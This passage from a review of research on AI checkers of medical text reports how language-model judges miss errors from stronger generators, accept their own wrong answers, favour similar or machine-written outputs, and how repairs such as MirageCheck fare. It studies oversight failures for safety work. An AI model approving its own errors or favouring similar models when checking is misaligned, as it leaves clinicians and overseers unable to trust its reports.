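A checker with a BCR below 25% can still do better than a coin. A coin gets both notes wrong as often as it gets both right, whereas most of these models get both wrong less often. The share of pairs with both verdicts right, minus the share with both wrong, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. MedGemma with 27 billion parameters had a BCR of 23.1%, a sensitivity of 61.2% and a specificity of 56.0%, so it must have got both notes wrong in only about 6% of pairs. It could therefore detect some of the errors, despite being one of the 13 models below 25%. The small Gemma got both notes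 right in 4.6% of pairs and both wrong in about 3%, so there is almost no evidence that it could detect the errors.

The models usually gave both notes the same verdict, which lowered the BCR. If the two verdicts were independent, the BCR would equal sensitivity times specificity. It was lower than that for every model on every test set, averaging 73% of that value. The models apparently responded more to something the two versions share, such as the difficulty of the case or the style of the note, than to the sentence that differs.

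The wording of the prompt could also change the verdicts greatly. The cautious prompt told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was unclear. On the MEDEC notes, with randomness turned off, it raised MedGemma 27B's false acceptance rate from 16% to 81% and cut its false alarm rate from 65% to 8%. The average of sensitivity and specificity fell only from 60% to 56%, so the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The cautious prompt did help in some cases. On the English MedErrBench notes, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a BCR as low as 9.0% with the neutral prompt and as high as 45.2% with the cautious one.

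The share of notes flagged also varied with language. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. More of the Japanese notes contain errors (64%, against 50% of the Chinese), but that difference is too small to explain the gap. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's error rates measured in English will hold for notes in another language.

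Larger models did better overall, but not at every step up in size. Qwen 3's average BCR fell from 17.0% with 4 billion parameters to 12.1% with 8 billion, then rose to 28.0% with 32 billion. Medical training helped in four of five comparisons between similar models, and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had more than twice the 10.2% BCR of the general Gemma 3 of the same size. In MedHallu, by contrast, medically trained models did no better on average than general ones, and did clearly worse when the models were given the source passage.

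### Finding the sentence but misjudging it

The prompts in the paired study required each model to quote the text it considered wrong. Zhang and Beheshti used these quotations to examine the pairs in which a model flagged both notes. On the faulty MEDEC notes, the quotation matched the sentence with the error 69% of the time, whereas a sentence chosen at random would match 12.6% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence in both versions and called both wrong. For example, it might object both to a note that names one bacterium as the cause of an infection and to the corrected note that names another.

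The researchers conclude that the models can locate an error but can't judge it. If so, a checker's flag might still be useful for showing a clinician which sentence to look up. Another explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge, is that the models quote the most prominent diagnosis or treatment in every note without noticing anything wrong. The prompt listed diagnoses, treatments and similar decisions as the places where errors occur, and the planted errors always concern one of these, so a model that did this would often quote the right sentence. This explanation accounts just as well for how often models quoted the same sentence in the correct note.

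The study's scope is limited because every planted error replaces one statement with another and none of the open models was trained for the task.

### A small checker trained on planted errors

Training can considerably change how well a model finds planted errors. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning as right or wrong. For each of 6,500 medical questions, they paired a correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted copy. Language models wrote the errors, which fall into 14 types, such as changing a number, inventing a test result or removing a safety check. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. On average, a corrupted chain has 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

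The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. A checker that flags nearly everything therefore scores badly. For instance, QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, and scored 39.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of 20 models that worked from a prompt alone. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 57.5% from a prompt and 86.6% after training on similar chains of steps for 6,870 other questions.

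| Checker | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 21.0% | 25.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, trained on this benchmark | 24.3% | 4.8% | 86.6% |
| Med-PRM-Reward, trained on other medical data | 16.2% | 60.1% | 56.1% |

The trained model leads entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. It flagged at least one step in only 2.0% of the chains without errors, but it missed slightly more wrong steps than GPT-5.4 did. It could still be the better checker in practice, because false alarms were the main weakness of the strong models in the MEDEC tests.

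It caught 97.5% of steps with altered numbers, but only 53.4% of errors in which the reasoning skipped a necessary earlier step and 68.8% of missed safety checks. The last two types are errors of omission, such as not checking for allergies before prescribing a drug.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also uneven because the small model was trained on thousands of errors of the same 14 types, made by the same procedure, while GPT-5.4 had only instructions. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model without the examples of missed safety checks. Its detection rate for those errors was 20 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on an equally large set that kept most of the examples. The small model's skill thus depends partly on having seen the type of error before, and a generator in real use will also make errors of other types.

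The planted errors may also leave traces in the wording. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program on word statistics alone. They gave it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the reasoning. On a set of correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, it scored 67.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Some of the errors can therefore be recognised without following the medical argument. The trained Qwen3 could have learned to rely on such traces, because it was trained on the same kind of error, but this result doesn't show that it did.

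Results on other material are mixed. Med-PRM-Reward, a medical checker with different training, did no better on this benchmark than many models that were only given a prompt. The trained Qwen3 did well on one test of mathematical reasoning but caught only 24.7% of the wrong steps on another. A Llama model with the same training scored slightly higher than Qwen3 on the medical test (87.2%) and much lower on both mathematical tests. Mathematics is a severe test for a medical checker, so these results don't establish how well one would catch new kinds of medical errors. They do show that a model's high score on the kinds of errors it was trained to catch is a poor predictor of its performance on other material.

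### What a planted error leaves out

A planted error usually leaves the rest of the text intact. In the note about the baseball player, the examination findings still support the right diagnosis, so a checker can find the error by noticing the mismatch. The rule for the Washington hospital notes guaranteed such a mismatch. A strong generator that gets the diagnosis wrong may instead describe the findings, treatment and follow-up to fit it. The note would then be consistent and contain far fewer clues, so a checker would need the original record or considerable medical knowledge to see the problem.

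A planted error can also be in an easy case that a strong generator would never get wrong. A generator's own errors occur mostly in hard cases, which the checker may find hard too, so catch rates on planted errors can be too high. They can also be too low, as in MedHallu, which selected for false answers that had already fooled at least one model.

How well a checker catches an error may also depend on who wrote the text around it. In MedPRMBench, human experts wrote some of the original chains and language models wrote the others. The trained checker caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in the expert-written chains and 69.1% in the machine-written ones, which are closer to what a checker would see in a pipeline. The two groups use different sets of questions, so authorship may not be the only reason for the gap.

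In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) tested the same checkers on planted errors and on errors that models had made themselves. They trained several models on a large collection of true and false medical statements. The false ones included wrong exam answers, details swapped between patients' records, and sentences that a language model had altered to contradict the source. On new statements of the same kind, training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score, the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements, from 0.70 to 0.90. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.87 without this training.

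The researchers then used the altered hospital notes from MEDEC, this time asking about single sentences. Three of the trained 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.98. The same three scored between 0.52 and 0.64 on 170 statements from machine-written summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, some of which contained natural hallucinations. Guessing would give about 0.5. Part of this gap may come from how the MEDEC sentences were chosen. The false ones always concerned a diagnosis, a treatment or a cause of infection, while the true ones were random sentences from the notes, so a model could tell them apart by topic alone. Training did help one of the three on natural errors. HallOumi, which already specialised in checking claims, improved from 0.44 to 0.64 on the conversation summaries. Llama 3 improved from 0.91 to 0.98 on the planted errors, but its score on the summaries was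 0.54 before training and 0.52 after it.

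## Tests on text and answers that models produced themselves

Planted errors come from researchers, so they cannot show whether a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Testing this requires the same checkers to judge wrong answers from models of different ability. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Variation in Verification*, where each of 15 models checked answers from all 15, including its own. The questions are not specifically medical, but the results show most clearly what happens when the model producing the answers becomes more capable than the one checking them.

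### One checker, weak and strong generators

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems written in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers measured its ability by its share of correct answers. They then selected eight answers per model and question, half of them wrong where possible. The checker received the question and the full worked answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

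In mathematics, Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weaker Llama 3.1 (8 billion), but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 (32 billion). Qwen3 is less than half the size of Qwen2.5, but it solved about 60% of one group of hard problems, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5.

Nearly all the checkers rejected fewer wrong answers as the generators improved. The trend persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, used a checker with 235 billion parameters or let the checkers reason at length. Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this share approached 100% for the strongest generators. A checker is therefore likely to accept a strong generator's answer whether it is right or wrong.

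To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured false acceptances only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. This excludes many easy problems that only the weak models got wrong, so the 32% may not hold for all of Llama's errors.

If the two rates held generally, replacing the weak generator with the strong one could increase the number of undetected errors. Of 100 errors by the weak generator, 32 would pass the check. If the strong generator made 50 errors, about 42 would pass. The strong generator would have to make fewer than 39 errors to leave fewer undetected than the weak one did. Popov and Strigini had described this possibility for conventional software.

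### Why the errors of strong models pass

Weak models often contradict themselves. One problem was to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly wrote that the sum is odd if only one of them picks 2, but then counted this case among the even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5 rejected the answer. When a strong model is wrong, it is more likely to have overlooked a case at the start and reasoned correctly from there, so no step conflicts with any other. The clinical equivalent would be a note in which every finding fits the wrong diagnosis.

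To test this explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These faults were rarer in wrong answers from more capable generators.

False alarms have a different cause. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false alarms involved this kind of mistake. False alarms therefore became more common as questions got harder, whereas false acceptances showed no clear relation to difficulty.

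On hard reasoning problems with only three or four options, the average of two rates, correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A checker that picks the same wrong option as the generator accepts that error, and it also rejects the right answer when another model gives it.

### When a stronger checker adds little

A better checker did not always help. The researchers measured how much GPT-4o and a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, each raised the share of correct answers among those it accepted. On the easiest and hardest problems, and on answers from strong generators, the small model could replace GPT-4o, but only because neither helped much. Both raised the share by about 10 percentage points at most in these cases.

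A checker's own ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where its correlation with checking accuracy was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the most able checkers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their checking accuracy on those problems differed by about 10 points. A model can reach the right answer itself and still accept someone else's solution that contains a subtle mistake. High scores on medical exams are therefore not enough to show that a model is a good checker.

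Another option is to have the small model generate answers and the large one check them. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was right 93.8% of the time. Of the answers GPT-4o accepted when checking, 95.4% were correct, about the same as when it answered the problems itself (95.2%). GPT-4o produced 193 tokens (pieces of words) per answer when checking, compared with 482 when generating. The small model was already nearly as accurate as GPT-4o on these problems, so the result may not hold for tasks where the difference in accuracy is large.

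The knowledge questions are closer to medicine. They are college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, drawn from 14 subjects, including health. Checkers again rejected fewer wrong answers as the generators improved, which is evidence that the problem extends beyond mathematics. On hard questions, more able checkers did no better than less able ones. The researchers pooled all 14 subjects and reported no separate result for health, so there is no false acceptance rate for medical questions.

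### Errors that doctors found in machine-written text

Medical studies rarely vary the generator in this way. Most take text from one or a few models, have clinicians mark the errors, and compare several checkers' verdicts with the clinicians'.

Pakull and colleagues audited German letters to cancer patients that contain only errors a model made itself. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote the letters, which explain in plain language what a panel of specialists recommended after genetic tests on the tumour. Two oncologists reviewed 710 sections, and a section counted as wrong if either found a major or critical error.

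The best of the six judges, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, missed 10.2% of the faulty sections (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Qwen3 is more than three times the size of the generator, so this result is not evidence that a weaker model can check a stronger one. Only Magistral Small (24 billion parameters) and MedGemma (27 billion) were smaller than the generator. MedGemma missed about 77% of the faulty sections with a simple prompt and 87% with detailed rules.

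Even for the best judge, the miss rate depended heavily on the prompt. It was 10% with detailed rules, about 20% with the simple prompt and about 35% when the prompt contained examples. A version of the same model that reasons at length missed 38% with the detailed rules, although more of its flags were right. The judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers reran them. The one with the fewest misses was the least consistent, with an average disagreement of 10.3% per section across three runs.

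Small checkers did much better in the study by Aali and colleagues. The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 missed 16.1% of unsafe texts, about the same as GPT-4o (16.5%), which had no such training, but it raised more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 texts were unsafe, then at the measured rates Qwen3 would flag 223 of the 900 safe texts and GPT-4o would flag 125. Of the texts Qwen3 passed, 2.3% would be unsafe, compared with 2.1% of those GPT-4o passed.

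After the same kind of training, GPT-4o mini passed 15.2% of unsafe texts and flagged 16.9% of safe ones, which is close to GPT-4o's performance. Combining the verdicts of three trained open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters resulted in fewer unsafe texts being passed (10.1%) but more safe ones being flagged (31.4%).

The training used no labels from physicians. GPT-4o wrote a clean and a deliberately damaged version of each text, then graded both without being told how severe the damage was meant to be. The researchers kept a pair only if the grades fitted the intended severity. They calculated the fit as

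1 − (a² + (b − d)² + (b − a − d)²) / 6,

where d is the intended severity on a scale from 0 to 1, a is the grade for the clean version and b is the grade for the damaged one. A pair needed a score of at least 0.9. If GPT-4o graded the clean text as harmless and a text meant to be highly dangerous one level too low, the pair scored 0.96 and stayed in. If the second grade was two levels too low, the pair scored 0.85 and dropped out.

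This filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples. Training on them gave the small Qwen3 an F1 score of 52.7% for grading risk on the four-level scale, compared with 51.1% for training on all the examples. When Qwen3 generated and graded its own training examples, its score rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%. Qwen3's improvement therefore came mainly from GPT-4o, and it may also have learned to miss some of what GPT-4o misses.

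GPT-4o has such blind spots. In one test case, a chest X-ray report described no sign of pneumonia, but the machine-written summary called the findings "suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded the summary as high risk, while the untrained GPT-4o graded it as low risk and did not mention the false pneumonia finding.

The researchers had asked for errors in most of the test texts, but the generator often didn't follow its instructions, so the texts contained both requested and spontaneous errors. The physicians graded the texts without knowing the instructions. The paper's main text doesn't name the generator, so the capability gap between it and the checkers is unknown. The requested errors could be one reason small checkers did better here than on the German letters, but the two studies also differ in language, training and type of document.

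### Hallucinations in summaries for radiologists

A Russian study found small judge models almost useless for this purpose. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters summarise the records of 30 patients who had had abdominal scans. Eighteen radiologists assessed the 180 summaries, with three agreeing on a verdict for each. Six judge models with 21 to 33 billion parameters then assessed the same summaries.

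The study gives no miss rates. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when raters rank everything in the same order. For relevance, the best judge reached 0.76. For the presence of hallucinations, the six judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55. With two raters and the usual correction for ties, W equals (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their rankings, so unrelated verdicts would give 0.5 and the hallucination scores would show little or no agreement. The paper doesn't mention a correction for ties, and without one there could be some real agreement despite these scores. The researchers advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations.

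Their examples include judges accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which the record did not mention, and the judge passed it. Another judge wrongly marked an X-ray dated 4 April 2025 as missing from the record. Neither case required medical knowledge. A third summary described a squamous cell carcinoma of the lung as non-small-cell lung cancer, a broader category that includes it, and the judge flagged this as unsupported. Checking that description required knowledge of the medical classification as well as the record.

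T-Pro 2.0, a version of Qwen3 with further training on Russian text, generally agreed with the radiologists more than the original did on qualities such as relevance and completeness, but it did no better on hallucinations. With the shorter prompt, it scored 0.47 and the original scored 0.52. Both scored 0.42 with the longer prompt.

### Choosing the better of two summaries

Judges also rate or compare texts, for instance to help a hospital choose a generator. Pakull and colleagues tested this on 35 pairs of discharge summaries, with one summary in each pair written by a person and the other by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Four clinicians compared the summaries on five points, including completeness. When the researchers replaced the clinicians with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model about half the generator's size, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons (confidence interval 27% to 58%).

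The judge chose the machine version more often than the clinicians did. The clinicians preferred the human version in 84.6% of comparisons and the machine version in 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. The judge preferred the machine version in 33.7% and never declared a tie. All six judges leaned towards machine-written text, and some did so more strongly than the model that had written it, so the bias can't be mainly due to models recognizing their own writing. The researchers suspect that the judges reward stylistic features that language models share.

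A similar bias affected ratings of single texts. When gpt-oss rated the accuracy of Qwen3's summaries of medical reports on a five-point scale, its scores averaged 0.66 points higher than the clinicians'. A pipeline that accepted every summary above a fixed score would therefore accept more summaries with gpt-oss's ratings than with the clinicians'. These tests measure preferences and scores, so the 41.7% is not a share of missed errors.

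### A filter inside an agent system

A checker can also work during a task instead of after it. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source system in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. Llama 4 played a doctor who questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis. A second instance of Llama 4 turned the doctor's output into a message to the patient and filtered out invented content.

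The researchers read the system's reasoning in 214 cases and counted two kinds of hallucination: answers the patient never gave and test results the doctor never requested. They found 728, of which the filter blocked 532 (73%). The other 196 got through in 149 of the 214 cases (70%). A filter can therefore stop most individual errors and still leave at least one in most cases. Both kinds should be fairly easy to detect by comparing the reasoning with the conversation and the requested results.

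Even the 73% may be too favourable. The researchers counted a hallucination as blocked if the doctor's message to the patient did not treat it as fact, so the figure includes hallucinations that would not have appeared in the message even without a filter. They also did not report how often the filter removed true statements.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure of 89.9%. This appears to compare the 1,516 hallucinations that the original system produced on two sets of cases with the 155 that remained in a version with new prompts and more use of tools. On the same two sets, the filter itself blocked 73% of hallucinations in the original system and 83% in the new one. Diagnoses were about as accurate in cases where a hallucination got through as in the others. The researchers suggest this may be because a hallucination sometimes led the system to gather more information.

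### Checking against explicit rules

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most favourable claim for checkers. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The study used 80 short clinical problems of four kinds: cause and effect, combinations such as drug and dose, conflicting evidence, and risk. One model call identified the kind of problem, a second solved it by a written procedure, a third checked the solution and a fourth corrected it.

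The procedures turn a broad medical judgement into narrower questions. In one problem, the text lists only mild side effects, and the statement is that the drug was effective and well tolerated. The rule for cause and effect requires evidence of an outcome and a comparison. The text contains neither, so a checker can reject the claim of effectiveness without knowing anything about the drug. Combinations are harder to check this way. To reject a leukaemia treatment of 120 mg/m² of fludarabine a day for 14 days, the checker must know that the standard is 25 mg/m² a day for five days, and must also consider the patient's age.

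Jullien and colleagues report that checkers were often more accurate than solvers, scoring up to 98% on cause and effect when the model had to identify the kind of problem itself. They conclude that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning, especially where the rules make violations clear.

Their figures do not support this conclusion. For every model and kind of problem, the checker's accuracy equals the share of the solver's first answers that were right, which is the result a checker would get by approving every answer. On combinations, for example, GPT-4o mini got 15.6% of its first answers right, and its accuracy as a checker was also 15.6%. The checkers did better only when compared with the final answers, which were never more accurate than the first ones.

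The study offers evidence that structure helps a model solve problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35.7% of risk problems correctly when it answered directly and 81.2% with the full procedure. Explicit rules might also help a checker, as access to the source passage did in MedHallu, but these results do not establish that.

### Which checkers were weaker, and how old the models are

Only Zhou and colleagues measured both models' ability on the task itself and included many pairings with a weaker checker. The medical studies allow the models to be compared only by size, or not at all.

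| Study | Generator | Checker | Was the checker weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models | The same 15 models | Yes, in about half of the pairings |
| Pakull and colleagues, patient letters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Six judges, 24 to 235 billion | Two were smaller |
| Pakull and colleagues, discharge summaries | Qwen3, 235 billion | gpt-oss, 120 billion, in the substitution test | It was smaller |
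| Aali and colleagues | Not named in the main text | Ten models, from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Unknown |
| Borisov and colleagues | Six models, 3 to 70 billion | Six judges, 21 to 33 billion | All were smaller for 30 of the 180 summaries |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 4 | Llama 4 | No |
| Jullien and colleagues | Four models | The same model as the generator | No |

*VeriFact* also used the same model to produce the text and to check it. Pakull and colleagues quote 93.2% agreement with clinicians from its 2026 journal version, but that figure doesn't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one either.

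The models in these studies are old as of December 2026. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. The newest model used to generate clinical text is the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from July 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. If the trend that Zhou and colleagues found continues, a checker from 2024 or 2025 would miss a larger share of these newer models' errors. But small checkers have also improved, and none of these studies pairs a current small checker with a current large generator.

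## Measurements of errors that checker and checked share

A checker is likely to pass a generator's wrong answer if it would have given the same answer. Researchers can measure how often two models give the same wrong answer by setting many models the same exam and comparing their mistakes, which doesn't require running any checks.

### How often models pick the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Leaving out the other questions matters because two accurate models agree most of the time by being right.

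Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one on 33% of the questions they both got wrong. The average pair did so on 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement there is lower, at 12.7%, and the average pair agreed on 42.3%.

A common developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, other things being equal. A common base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The Helm regression gives this estimate for two models from different developers:

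agreement = 0.602 + 0.055a + 0.054b + 0.026ab,

where a and b are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. Two models that are both one standard deviation above average would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. If one is above and the other below, the estimate is 58%, and if both are below, it is 52%. Individual pairs can be far from these estimates. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

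Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, a vote among the five best models scored 91.1%, compared with 90.0% for the best model alone.

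### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than independent models with the same accuracy would. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so they would agree by chance on 65.3% of the questions. If they give the same answer to 75% of the questions, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice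 from a near tie.

The researchers then tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though the smaller Qwen scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

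Similarity and marks are linked partly because accurate models resemble each other and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, which agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. But all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has tested whether making a model less similar to another, without changing its ability, makes it a better judge.

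### A weaker checker differs more but knows less

In these results, when a strong and a weak model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer less often than two strong models do. But a weak checker also gets more of the generator's failed questions wrong, so the lower agreement rate does not necessarily favour a weak checker.

A checker can answer the question itself and reject any answer that differs from its own. Its false acceptance rate is then the share of the generator's errors on which it is also wrong, multiplied by the share of those on which the two wrong answers match. As an invented example, suppose a strong checker is wrong on 60% of the generator's errors and a weak one on 80%. Using the Helm estimates for how often the wrong answers match, 74% for the strong checker and 58% for the weak one, the strong checker would accept 44% of the errors and the weak one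 46%. The two rates are close because the weak checker, though wrong more often, is less likely to give the same wrong answer as the generator.

A weaker checker would raise more false alarms. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading the others. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones, because such a judge rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong. A weak checker would often reject a strong generator's correct answers in this way.

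Real checkers also read the generator's explanation, and a model that cannot solve the problem may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is persuasive. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that checkers reject fewer wrong answers as generators improve. Small judges may also favour similar models more strongly than large judges do. In Goel and colleagues' study, the correlation between a judge's similarity to a model and the marks it gave that model, after correcting for accuracy, was 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.42 for the 72-billion one. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.65 with 8 billion parameters and 0.45 with 70 billion.

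### Medical image models that approve their own errors

The most detailed medical measurement comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions about medical images, such as X-rays and microscope slides. In this audit, called VeriMap, each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new session and judged whether the answer was correct. The models checked themselves and peers of similar size, so the study does not show what happens when a weak model checks a strong one.

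On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The worked examples on theory use this figure as the false acceptance rate. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model with medical training. The average of two rates, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models also checked their answers on samples of general and medical images, and all five accepted a larger share of their errors on the medical images, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

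A model that approves almost everything will approve its own errors too. To separate this leniency from a bias towards a model's own errors, the researchers had all six models judge 20,394 wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced them. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

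The models also favoured their own correct answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their preference for their own answers was 7 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Much of that difference came from Gemma 4, which had a gap of 26 points. The gap was close to zero for Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, so a general preference for their own answers, right or wrong, could explain their results.

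Even when the models reworked questions they had got wrong with their earlier answers hidden, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. In a follow-up analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct. The models misread the image in the same way twice, so having to judge a plausible answer is not the main difficulty.

Their verdicts also depended only weakly on the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar one in the same dataset and repeated the check. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some of the replacement images may have shown the same finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image.

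Most errors persisted when the generator used the checker's verdict and explanation to revise its answer. After five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but approved by the checker. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because some revisions replaced right answers with wrong ones. A clinical pipeline that sends drafts back until they pass could fail in the same way if its checker shares the generator's errors.

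### Giving the checker a narrower question

Jin and colleagues designed a repair, MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers a model has accepted. Suppose the question is which lung has fluid around it on a chest X-ray, and the model has answered "left" and approved that answer. The repair has three steps:

1. Contrast: The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it says "right". A separate call, without the image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "Below which lung is the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm blurred?"
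2. Measure: A new call receives the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records that the corner below the right lung is blurred.
3. Bind: Another call receives this note and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer came first. It chooses the answer that the note supports. The choice is "right", so the system withdraws its approval of "left".

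The second answer serves only to identify what to look for and does not count as a vote. Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck reduced false acceptances from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, reached 59.4%, so the improvement over that method was 14.6 points. (Another of the paper's tables implies 19.4 points.)

MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers. The researchers report both rates for one dataset, PMC-VQA, and compare the method with simpler ways of rejecting more answers:

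| Method | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Withdraw the same number of approvals at random | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Answer again and withdraw approval if the answers differ | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

False alarms doubled, but false acceptances fell by about twice as much as false alarms rose. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. MirageCheck makes about nine model calls per question, but a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers in a test where MirageCheck accepted 56%. On the most difficult dataset, MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers but was no better overall at separating right answers from wrong ones.

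In the five-round test, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, about where it started. It prevented the decline but did not help the models correct their errors. For MedGemma on three of the five datasets, it increased the share of initially wrong answers that gained approval at some point.

A further experiment supports the idea that the checker needs the particular fact that decides the question. Five of the models judged statements about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when they supplied a true but irrelevant coordinate. These small models often failed to use the deciding fact even when they were given it.

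### Errors that leave no contradiction

In deployment, nobody has the right answers needed to count shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, investigated how much can be learned about these errors from the models' verdicts alone. They had 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge a fixed set of true and false claims from five datasets. Neither model in a pair had written the claims.

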